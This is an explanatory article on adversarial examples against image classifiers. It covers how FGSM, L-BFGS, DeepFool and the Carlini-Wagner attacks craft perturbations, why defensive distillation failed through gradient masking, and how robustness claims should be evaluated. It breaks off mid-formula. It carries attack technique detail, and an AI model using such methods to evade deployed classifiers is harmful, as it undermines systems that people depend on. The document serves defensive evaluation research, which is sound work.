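# Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the standards for claiming that a defence is robust

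## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

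NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples back to 2004, when researchers evaded the linear classifiers in spam filters, and notes a forerunner from 1988. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found that deep image classifiers had the same weakness.

Researchers then proposed defences and had to show that they worked. From 2016 the usual way was to run published attacks against a defence and report how well the model held up. The most respected attacks were DeepFool and those of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. This method proved unreliable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), written by a group that included many of the field's leading attackers and defenders, reports that other researchers quickly show most papers proposing defences to be wrong.

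### Logits, softmax and the gradient

An image classifier is a function. It takes in pixel values, which usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and computes one score for each class it knows. These scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z₁ … zₘ into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat", which has the highest logit and therefore the highest probability. People tend to read this probability as the model's confidence, but the panda example shows that it can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

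Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong each answer is. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, using backpropagation, the same routine that computes gradients in training. This gradient has one number for each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter.

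Most of the experiments use three image collections. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the panda example used a classifier trained on it.

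### The size of a change

To say that a change is slight, one needs a way to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three distances in wide use, all of them Lp norms. If v is the change, the new image x′ minus the original x, then

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 2, the norm is L2, the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates and the norm becomes L-infinity, the largest change to any one pixel. L0 counts the pixels that differ, and its name is a convention because the formula breaks down at p = 0.

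Which of two changes to an image is larger can depend on the norm. If a grey image of four pixels changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2), the difference is (0, 0.1, 0, −0.2). Two pixels differ, so L0 is 2. L2 is the square root of 0.01 + 0.04, about 0.22, and L-infinity, the largest change to any pixel, is 0.2. If all four pixels of the original image change by 0.1 each instead, L0 rises to 4, while L2 falls to 0.2 and L-infinity to 0.1. A model can be robust in one norm but not in another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it states the norm.

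None of these norms matches how people judge similarity. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, yet all three distances from the original can be large. Carlini and Wagner don't choose a best norm and leave the search for a better distance to others. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits stated in Lp norms fit real threats poorly, but they keep them because the limits are exact, so researchers can test claims about them. They add that a model that fails within these limits will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Withstanding attacks within the limits does not show that a model would withstand that attacker.

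### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon". How much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures for each of their attacks: one for a random wrong class, one for the easiest class to reach and one for the hardest. In some applications, such as malware detection, only one direction matters, because attackers want malicious programs to be classified as harmless and nobody gains from the reverse.

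Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Definitions differ on what else such an attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network. NIST's definition adds the training data and also covers attackers who know what defence is in place. Knowledge of the defence matters a great deal. An attacker who has the weights but runs a standard attack, without taking the defence into account, is white-box only in the loose sense.

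A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may include probabilities or just the label. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the target, because an image that fools one network often fools another. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for instance the architecture but not the weights.

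Researchers test mostly in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights, even though few real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the enemy knows how the system works, because designs do not stay secret. A small secret such as a key is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. White-box robustness is also the stronger property, because a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, while the reverse does not hold.

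A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The same authors point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or so easy to refute that anyone can do it by painting over the whole image.

### L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as a minimisation problem: find the image x′ closest to x in L2 that the classifier labels t, a wrong class of the attacker's choosing, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is awkward. A label jumps from one class to the next and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. So they replaced the condition with a loss that falls smoothly as the model's answer moves towards t, and minimised

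c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + loss(x′, t)

Lowering c makes the label more likely to change but allows a bigger change to the image. The attack solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the one that gives an adversarial example at the smallest distance. It is called L-BFGS, after the general-purpose optimiser it uses.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that the L-BFGS attack took more than 50 seconds on a laptop for a single CIFAR-10 image, while the fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds on the same network.

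Goodfellow and colleagues introduced that second method, and their reasoning starts with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum w · x. A change η shifts the score by w · η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the biggest shift comes from moving every pixel by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The shift is then ε · m · n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with n. If w holds the weights for the gap between two classes' scores, ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, each pixel value shifts the gap by 0.001 on average. The total shift is 0.78 for an MNIST image and 3.07 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is three times the cat's lead over the dog in the example above.

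Deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the training loss J standing in for the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the attack increases the loss. A targeted version replaces y with the target label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Both versions compute one gradient and take one step.

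Experiments supported the guess. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a stronger maxout network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits easily at this ε because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%. The method is exact for logistic regression, which separates two classes with a linear score, so no other change within the limit is more damaging. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, the logistic regression model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For deeper models, the single step is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets it could not fool the network on every image, even when they made ε very large.

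### Smallest change and robust accuracy

L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method answer different questions, and each question has its own way of reporting robustness. L-BFGS is a minimum-norm attack: it looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The matching measure is the average, over test images, of that smallest distance,

average over (x, y) of min ‖x′ − x‖ such that C(x′) ≠ y

where C(x′) is the label the classifier gives. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the length of the image itself, so that a value of 0.02 means a change 2% as long as the picture.

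The fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack. The tester sets the budget, ε, beforehand and looks for any perturbation within it that causes an error. The matching measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. At a budget of zero, this is ordinary accuracy.

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose true smallest distance exceeds ε. Calculating it for every budget requires the distance for each image, not just the average. Suppose one model has smallest distances of 1.0 on each of four images, and another has 0.1, 0.1, 1.9 and 1.9. Both average 1.0. At a budget of 0.5, the first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At 1.5, the first drops to zero while the second stays at 50%. A single robust accuracy figure is just as incomplete as the average, because it applies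 to only one ε.

### Upper and lower bounds

Both measures refer to the worst that any attacker could do, which is usually impossible to compute. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit can only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, there are about 10³⁷⁴ images to check. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues give another reason why random noise is a weak attack. Its changes to the pixels are unrelated to the model's weights, so their effects on the score cancel on average.

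Researchers run attacks, which give only an upper bound on robustness. Suppose an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.3 from the original. The smallest change that causes a misclassification is then at most 0.3, and anyone can confirm this by feeding in the image and measuring the distance. If the attack finds nothing within 0.3, either no adversarial example exists there or the attack missed it, and the tester can't tell which. A lower bound requires a proof, now called a certificate, that covers every permitted change. Carlini and Wagner judged proofs to be sound but much harder to carry out, and noted that every attempt up to 2016 had needed approximations.

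An attack's upper bound on the smallest change needed to fool a network can be far above the true value. For GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method put the average smallest change at 4.7% of the image's norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got 0.19% with DeepFool on the same network and images, so the weaker attack made the model look about 25 times as robust.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary digits, and its error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But adversarial examples made on the original, undefended network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, so examples made without the defended model's gradients did slightly more damage than examples made with them. The defended network's robust accuracy was therefore at most 80.4%, rather than the 82.1% measured with the first attack, and the experiment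 doesn't show how far below 80.4% it was.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal. An attacker needs only one success, so the defender has to show that no successful attack exists, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A list of failed attacks cannot show that, but it can be decent evidence if the people who ran them tried hard to make them succeed. The first person to attack a new defence is usually its inventor, who has spent months on it and wants the attack to fail.

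## DeepFool and the distance to the decision boundary, 2015

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with its own label. These regions meet at the decision boundary, where the classifier's two highest scores are equal. The smallest change that alters an image's label moves the image just across the nearest part of the boundary, so the length of that change is the distance from the image to the boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) call this distance the margin in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*.

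The exact distance from an image to the decision boundary is usually infeasible to compute for a deep network, but easy to calculate for a linear classifier. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the smallest change that would reach the linear boundary, applies that change to the image and repeats.

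### The linear case

Take a classifier with a single score, f(x) = w · x + b, which predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. A change r shifts the score by w · r, so to reach the boundary the change must satisfy w · r = −f(x). Many changes do. The shortest one runs parallel to w, because any part of r at right angles to w adds length without affecting the score. Setting r = a·w gives a‖w‖² = −f(x), and therefore

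r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest change that takes x to the decision boundary projects x onto it and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4) and the score f(x) is 10, then ‖w‖ is 5, the boundary is 2 away and the shortest change is (−1.2, −1.6). A large score does not by itself mean that x is far from the boundary, because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary.

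With several classes, suppose the classifier currently predicts class c. Its boundary with a rival class k lies where f_k(x) = f_c(x). The difference between the two scores is itself a linear function, with weights w_k − w_c, so the two-class formula gives the distance to that boundary:

d_k = |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖

The smallest change that alters the label projects the image onto the boundary with the smallest d_k. The rival class with the smallest score gap does not always have the nearest boundary, because the gap may close slowly as the image moves.

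Here is an example with two inputs and three classes. The image is x = (2, 1), and the scores are

f₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ = 5

f₂ = 2x₂ + 1 = 3

f₃ = −x₁ + x₂ + 4 = 3

The classifier predicts class 1, and the other two classes each score 2 lower. For class 2 the difference in weights is (−2, 1), with length √5, so the boundary is 2/√5 = 0.894 away. For class 3 the difference is (−3, 0), with length 3, so the boundary is 2/3 = 0.667 away. DeepFool picks class 3 because its boundary is closer, and moves the image to (1.333, 1), where classes 1 and 3 tie at 3.667. To break the tie, it makes the change 2% longer. At (1.32, 1) the scores are 3.64 for class 1 and 3.68 for class 3, so the label changes.

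Moving towards class 2 would have required a larger perturbation than necessary. The nearest point on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is (1.2, 1.4), where both score 3.8, but class 3 already scores 4.2 there.

### From linear classifiers to networks

A network has no fixed weight vector for each class. Near the current image xᵢ, though, each score is roughly linear:

f_k(x) ≈ f_k(xᵢ) + ∇f_k(xᵢ) · (x − xᵢ)

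The gradients take the place of the weights. In each round, DeepFool computes the scores and their gradients at xᵢ, estimates the distance to every rival, picks the nearest rival l and adds the step

rᵢ = (|f_l − f_c| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_c‖²) · (∇f_l − ∇f_c)

DeepFool then repeats the calculation at the new point, where the nearest decision boundary may be with a different class. It stops when the predicted label changes. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps, multiplied by 1.02.

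A curved function of one variable shows why the extra 2% is necessary. Let f(x) = x² − 1 and start at x = 2, a distance of 1 from the boundary at x = 1. The score at the starting point is 3 and the slope is 4, so the first step is 0.75 and leads to 1.25. The next two steps lead to 1.025 and 1.0003. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so the label stays the same. Multiplying the total movement, 0.9997, by 1.02 puts the point at about 0.98, on the other side. This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool is equivalent to it when there are two classes. On the networks they tried, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds.

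DeepFool also works with other norms. For L-infinity, it estimates the distance to a rival class by dividing the score gap by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference. The step moves every pixel with a nonzero entry in the gradient difference by that distance, up or down according to the entry's sign. In the example above, both rivals are 0.667 away under this norm. The step resembles one from the fast gradient sign method, but DeepFool calculates its size from the score gap.

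### What DeepFool measured

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the two earlier attacks on six networks. The table gives the average change as a fraction of the image's length, with the running time per image in brackets. They measured the MNIST and CIFAR-10 times on a laptop and the ImageNet times on a graphics card. The L-BFGS attack has no ImageNet figures because it was too slow for that dataset.

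| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | – |
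| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | – |

DeepFool fooled Network in Network, a CIFAR-10 classifier, with changes averaging 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 12% for the fast gradient sign method. L-BFGS found changes almost as small as DeepFool's, at 2.4%, but took at least 45 times as long.

The last two rows give the first measurements of this kind on ImageNet. A change with a norm about 1/370 that of the image was enough to fool CaffeNet. GoogLeNet was more accurate, with a test error of 31.3% against CaffeNet's 42.6%, but less robust, since an even smaller change fooled it.

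The comparison somewhat disadvantages the fast gradient sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. The method is also designed for L-infinity, whereas the table uses L2. When they measured both attacks in L-infinity on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but by a factor of two to three instead of three and a half to five. On Network in Network, the figures were 0.008 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the fast gradient sign method.

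The averages also include images that the network already misclassified, because DeepFool measures the distance to any change in the predicted label, whether or not that label was correct. For these images, the smallest perturbation that changes the label may correct the mistake.

### The fine-tuning experiments

If DeepFool's examples lie just across the boundary, training on them might push the boundary away. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the data, using only altered images and half the original learning rate. They did this once with DeepFool's images and once with images from the fast gradient sign method. For comparison, they also continued training on the unaltered images. They then used DeepFool to measure the distance to the boundary.

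Training on DeepFool's images raised the average distance by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for Network in Network. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method sometimes lowered it. Accuracy on ordinary images followed a similar pattern. Network in Network's test error was 11.5% after training without adversarial examples, 11.2% with DeepFool's images and 21.2% with images from the fast gradient sign method.

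Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign method had changed the images too much. A large enough change can turn a handwritten 1 into something that really looks like a 7, and a network trained to call it a 1 learns something false. They tested this by training networks on images with DeepFool's perturbations doubled and tripled, and the networks became less robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method slightly improved accuracy on MNIST. But they had included the adversarial examples in the loss function from the start, so the two results don't contradict each other.

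Another experiment compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method as a way to measure robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained Network in Network further on images from the fast gradient sign method, this time with the learning rate cut by 90%. After each pass through the data, they measured robustness with each attack and divided the result by that attack's figure for the original network. Both curves therefore started at 1, and any difference between them came from the choice of attack.

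The fast gradient sign method showed a much larger gain in robustness than DeepFool did. It also did not detect the drop in robustness that DeepFool measured after the first pass of extra training. Someone using only the fast gradient sign method, the weaker attack, would have reported a large and steady improvement.

This is the earliest argument in the literature on these two attacks that measuring robustness with a poor tool leads to false claims about a defence. The network had trained on the same attack later used to test it, so it could learn to resist one large step along the sign of the gradient while smaller changes in other directions still fooled it. DeepFool's figures are also upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, so the experiment doesn't reveal the true gain in robustness. It does show that the size of the measured change, and at one point whether it was a gain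 or a loss, depended on the attack.

The same objection applies to the gains of 40% and 50%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained those networks on images made with DeepFool, then used DeepFool to measure the result. They justified the choice by saying that DeepFool was the most accurate attack in their comparison, which was true, but they had no stronger attack to check it against.

### How far DeepFool falls short

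DeepFool's inventors acknowledged that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. They called the method greedy. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the estimated boundary, although the aim is to find the boundary point nearest to the original image. If the gradient changes direction between steps, the path bends and can end farther from the original image than necessary.

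Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, identify several causes. DeepFool's steps include nothing to pull the image back towards the original. The attack stops at the first misclassified point without trying to shorten the change. It also ignores the permitted range of pixel values when computing a step, then clips any values outside it, so the resulting step may no longer be the shortest one to the estimated boundary.

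*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), a later paper co-written by one of DeepFool's inventors, tested how much this matters. It first proved that, for two classes, DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough to the image and the gradient between them neither gets too small nor changes too fast. The proof does not show whether that point is the nearest one.

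The nearest point lies exactly on the boundary, and the line from the image to it meets the boundary at a right angle. Both properties can be tested. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested the first by shrinking DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, a common image network. If a perturbation is minimal, shrinking it even slightly should restore the original label. The share of fooled images dropped sharply only when the perturbations were shrunk to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot explains only a small part of that excess.

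The perturbations also deviated from the perpendicular to the boundary. The cosine of the angle between the two should be 1, but it averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, and was only 0.14 on the ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees. On a Wide ResNet, a larger network, DeepFool's median change was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for the improved version in the same paper.

DeepFool performed worse on networks trained for robustness. On one such MNIST network, it failed outright on 6.6% of the images, and its median change was 5.31, compared with 1.26 for the best of the slower attacks.

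Errors of this size can make an estimate of robust accuracy badly wrong. Croce and Hein ran several attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, four of them adversarially trained, at five budgets each. In L2, DeepFool's estimate of robust accuracy was on average 20.7 percentage points higher than the lowest figure from any attack. The largest gap was 91.4 points, so an evaluation using DeepFool alone would have reported high robust accuracy for a network that had almost none. In L-infinity, the average gap was 14.6 points and the largest was 78.1.

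DeepFool's performance also depends on its software implementation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) scored each attack by how close it came to the best results from all the attacks combined, with 100% as the maximum. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 40.6% in one code library and 32.3% in another, against 92.9% for the best attack. But the better DeepFool version was faster, taking 21 seconds against 278 for the best attack.

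### Use as a measuring tool

DeepFool remained popular for studies that need thousands of distances because it is fast. Mickisch and colleagues used it to track the margin during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. The average margin jumped after the first pass through the training data, then shrank while accuracy on new images was still improving. Adversarial training slowed the decline considerably. Images that the network misclassified lay closer to the boundary on average than those it got right.

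These trends are reliable only if DeepFool's error stays roughly constant. That assumption seems reasonable within one network, and the decline is large. Comparing different networks is riskier because the angle error differed so much between LeNet and the ResNet-18.

Researchers still disagree in 2026 about using DeepFool. *QShield* (2026), which proposes a defence built on quantum circuits, describes it as a valuable tool for measuring how small a change can fool a classifier. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) did not include it among the seven minimum-norm attacks they assembled in *Adversarial Frontiers* for evaluating defences.

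### Targets, classes and gradients

The original DeepFool is untargeted because it moves the input towards whichever boundary seems nearest. Replacing the nearest rival class in the formula with a chosen class would make the attack targeted, and later researchers built similar variants.

Each round takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because the attack needs a gradient for every class, and ImageNet has 1,000. CleverHans, a library of attack code, computes gradients only for the classes with the highest scores. This saves time but can miss the nearest boundary, since a low-scoring class may still be close if its score rises quickly.

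DeepFool's most serious limitation for testing defences is that it needs informative gradients. The step formula divides by the squared length of the gradient difference. If that difference is zero, the step is undefined. If it is tiny and mostly rounding error, the formula produces a huge step in a meaningless direction. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the step, because the gap and the gradients grow together. But when DeepFool is run on probabilities and the network is extremely sure of its answer, the computer rounds the softmax output to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient vanishes even though the boundary may be very near. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool failed for this reason on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that their own attacks broke.

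## Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attacks, 2016

Defensive distillation is a training method meant to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to 0.5%. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 24 May 2016. By August, Carlini and Wagner had broken the defence twice, the second time with the attacks now named after them.

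### The four steps of the defence

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had devised distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one. The smaller network trains on the probabilities that the large one assigns to each class, which contain more information than the labels alone. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size because they wanted robustness rather than compression.

The method relies on a temperature T, a number that divides the logits before the softmax:

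softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

At temperature 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. At temperature 100, the cat, dog and horse logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The defender then does the following:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
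2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network at that temperature, with the teacher's probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. First, they argued that training on the teacher network's softer labels keeps a network from becoming overconfident and from fitting individual images too closely. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", while the ordinary label is just "7". Second, they calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of every probability with respect to every pixel. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

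### The evidence for it

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which several of them had published earlier. JSMA is a targeted L0 attack. It uses gradients to find the pair of pixels that would do most to raise the target class and lower the others, sets both to an extreme value and repeats. They stopped the attack once it had changed 112 pixel values, reasoning that people or an automatic detector would notice a larger change.

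Papernot et al. attacked 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, once for each of the nine wrong classes. On MNIST, 95.89% of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary network and 0.45% against one distilled at temperature 100. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.89% and 5.11%. Success fell as the temperature rose, on MNIST from 91% at temperature 1 to 24.67% at 5 and 1.34% at 20. Distillation changed test accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset.

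Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that an attacker would use. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the network distilled at temperature 100, but for only 8 on the ordinary network. The researchers took this to mean that distillation had made the network smoother, so that an attacker would have to change an image more to alter its label. But they ran their networks in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, so gradients this small can equally mean that the calculation lost precision.

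All the success rates came from one attack in one norm. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that L-BFGS or the fast gradient sign method might still work, although they thought distillation would probably help against them too. They also wrote that an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to exploit that knowledge.

### Why the older attacks failed

The calculation about gradients treats the logits as fixed, but training changes them. At temperature 100, the network can only give the right class a high probability if its logits are still large enough after being divided by 100. It therefore learns logits roughly 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by summing the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one.

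When the temperature drops to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these enlarged logits. Suppose the leading class's logit is 10 higher than the runner-up's on an ordinary network. The runner-up then has a probability of about exp(−10), or 0.000045, which is still usable. On the distilled network the lead is about 1,000, and exp(−1,000) is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a probability of exactly 0 for the runner-up and exactly 1 for the leader. The gradient of these probabilities also rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction in which to change the input.

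Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change their order, so a distilled network gives every image the same label at temperature 1 as at temperature 100, and its decision boundary does not move. Step 4 made the gradients vanish without moving any adversarial example further away, so any real gain in robustness would have to come from the training in steps 1 to 3. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients.

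JSMA had a second problem. Its original form uses the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it gives all logits equal weight. The attack may reject a pixel because it raises the logit of the least likely class from −100 to −90, although this makes no practical difference to the prediction. Distillation makes such irrelevant changes about 100 times larger. According to Carlini and Wagner, Papernot and colleagues tested distillation with a version of JSMA based on the softmax output, which failed because of the rounding.

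### July 2016

Carlini and Wagner (2016) published their first break in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They made small changes to JSMA. The main change was to divide the logits by 100 before the softmax, which undid step 4 inside the attack and restored the gradients. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time, changing 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner noted that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

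In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported further tests in the defence's favour. The fast gradient sign method with ε at 0.3 fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images. It fooled the network distilled at temperature 100 on fewer than 1.5% of them.

The two sets of results do not conflict. Papernot and McDaniel ran a published attack unchanged, whereas Carlini and Wagner worked out why one had failed and repaired it. Only the second kind of test could distinguish a robust network from one with unusable gradients.

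### The objective of the L2 attack

A repaired version of JSMA was enough to break distillation, but Carlini and Wagner wanted attacks strong enough to test other defences as well. Their main one is a targeted minimum-norm attack in L2. Like L-BFGS, it replaces the condition on the label with a function that an optimiser can reduce gradually. If δ is the change to the image x and t is the target class, the attack minimises

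‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The function f has to be zero or less exactly when the classifier's answer is t. The constant c sets how much weight f has compared with the size of the change.

Many functions satisfy this condition. Carlini and Wagner tried seven, running each on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table describes the functions in words because the formulas for two of them, the cross-entropy and the logarithm, appear to contain misprints. The average distances cover only successful attacks and are probably squared, since the finished attack averages 1.76 on MNIST.

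| Function to reduce | Average distance, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between the best other probability and the target's, no lower than zero | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| The same gap in probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
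| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between the best other logit and the target's, no lower than zero | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| The same gap in logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The three functions built directly on probabilities often found no adversarial example at all, and their average distances look good only because the hard cases are missing. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded but produced larger changes than the other functions that always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner describe it as the worst performer, but failing to find an adversarial example is a more important weakness than producing larger changes.

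With raw probabilities, no single value of c suits the whole search. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, while the probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the boundary. Take a network with two classes in which the target's logit is 14 below the other class's. The target's probability and its slope with respect to the gap are both about 0.0000008. Where the two classes tie, the slope is 0.25, about 300,000 times steeper. The search therefore needs an enormous c to start moving, but near the boundary such a c outweighs the distance term, and the attack pushes the image across regardless of how much the image changes. For the fourth function in the table, the search's final value of c averaged about a million.

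The gap in logits has no such flat stretch. Neither do the two logarithmic functions, because the logarithm largely cancels the exponential in the softmax, which is probably why they never failed either. Carlini and Wagner chose the sixth function, the plain gap in logits, which gave the smallest average distance among those that always succeeded. It also bypasses the softmax, so the rounding on a distilled network does not affect it.

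### Confidence, pixel limits and the search for c

The finished attack adds one parameter, κ (kappa). With Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of class i, the function is

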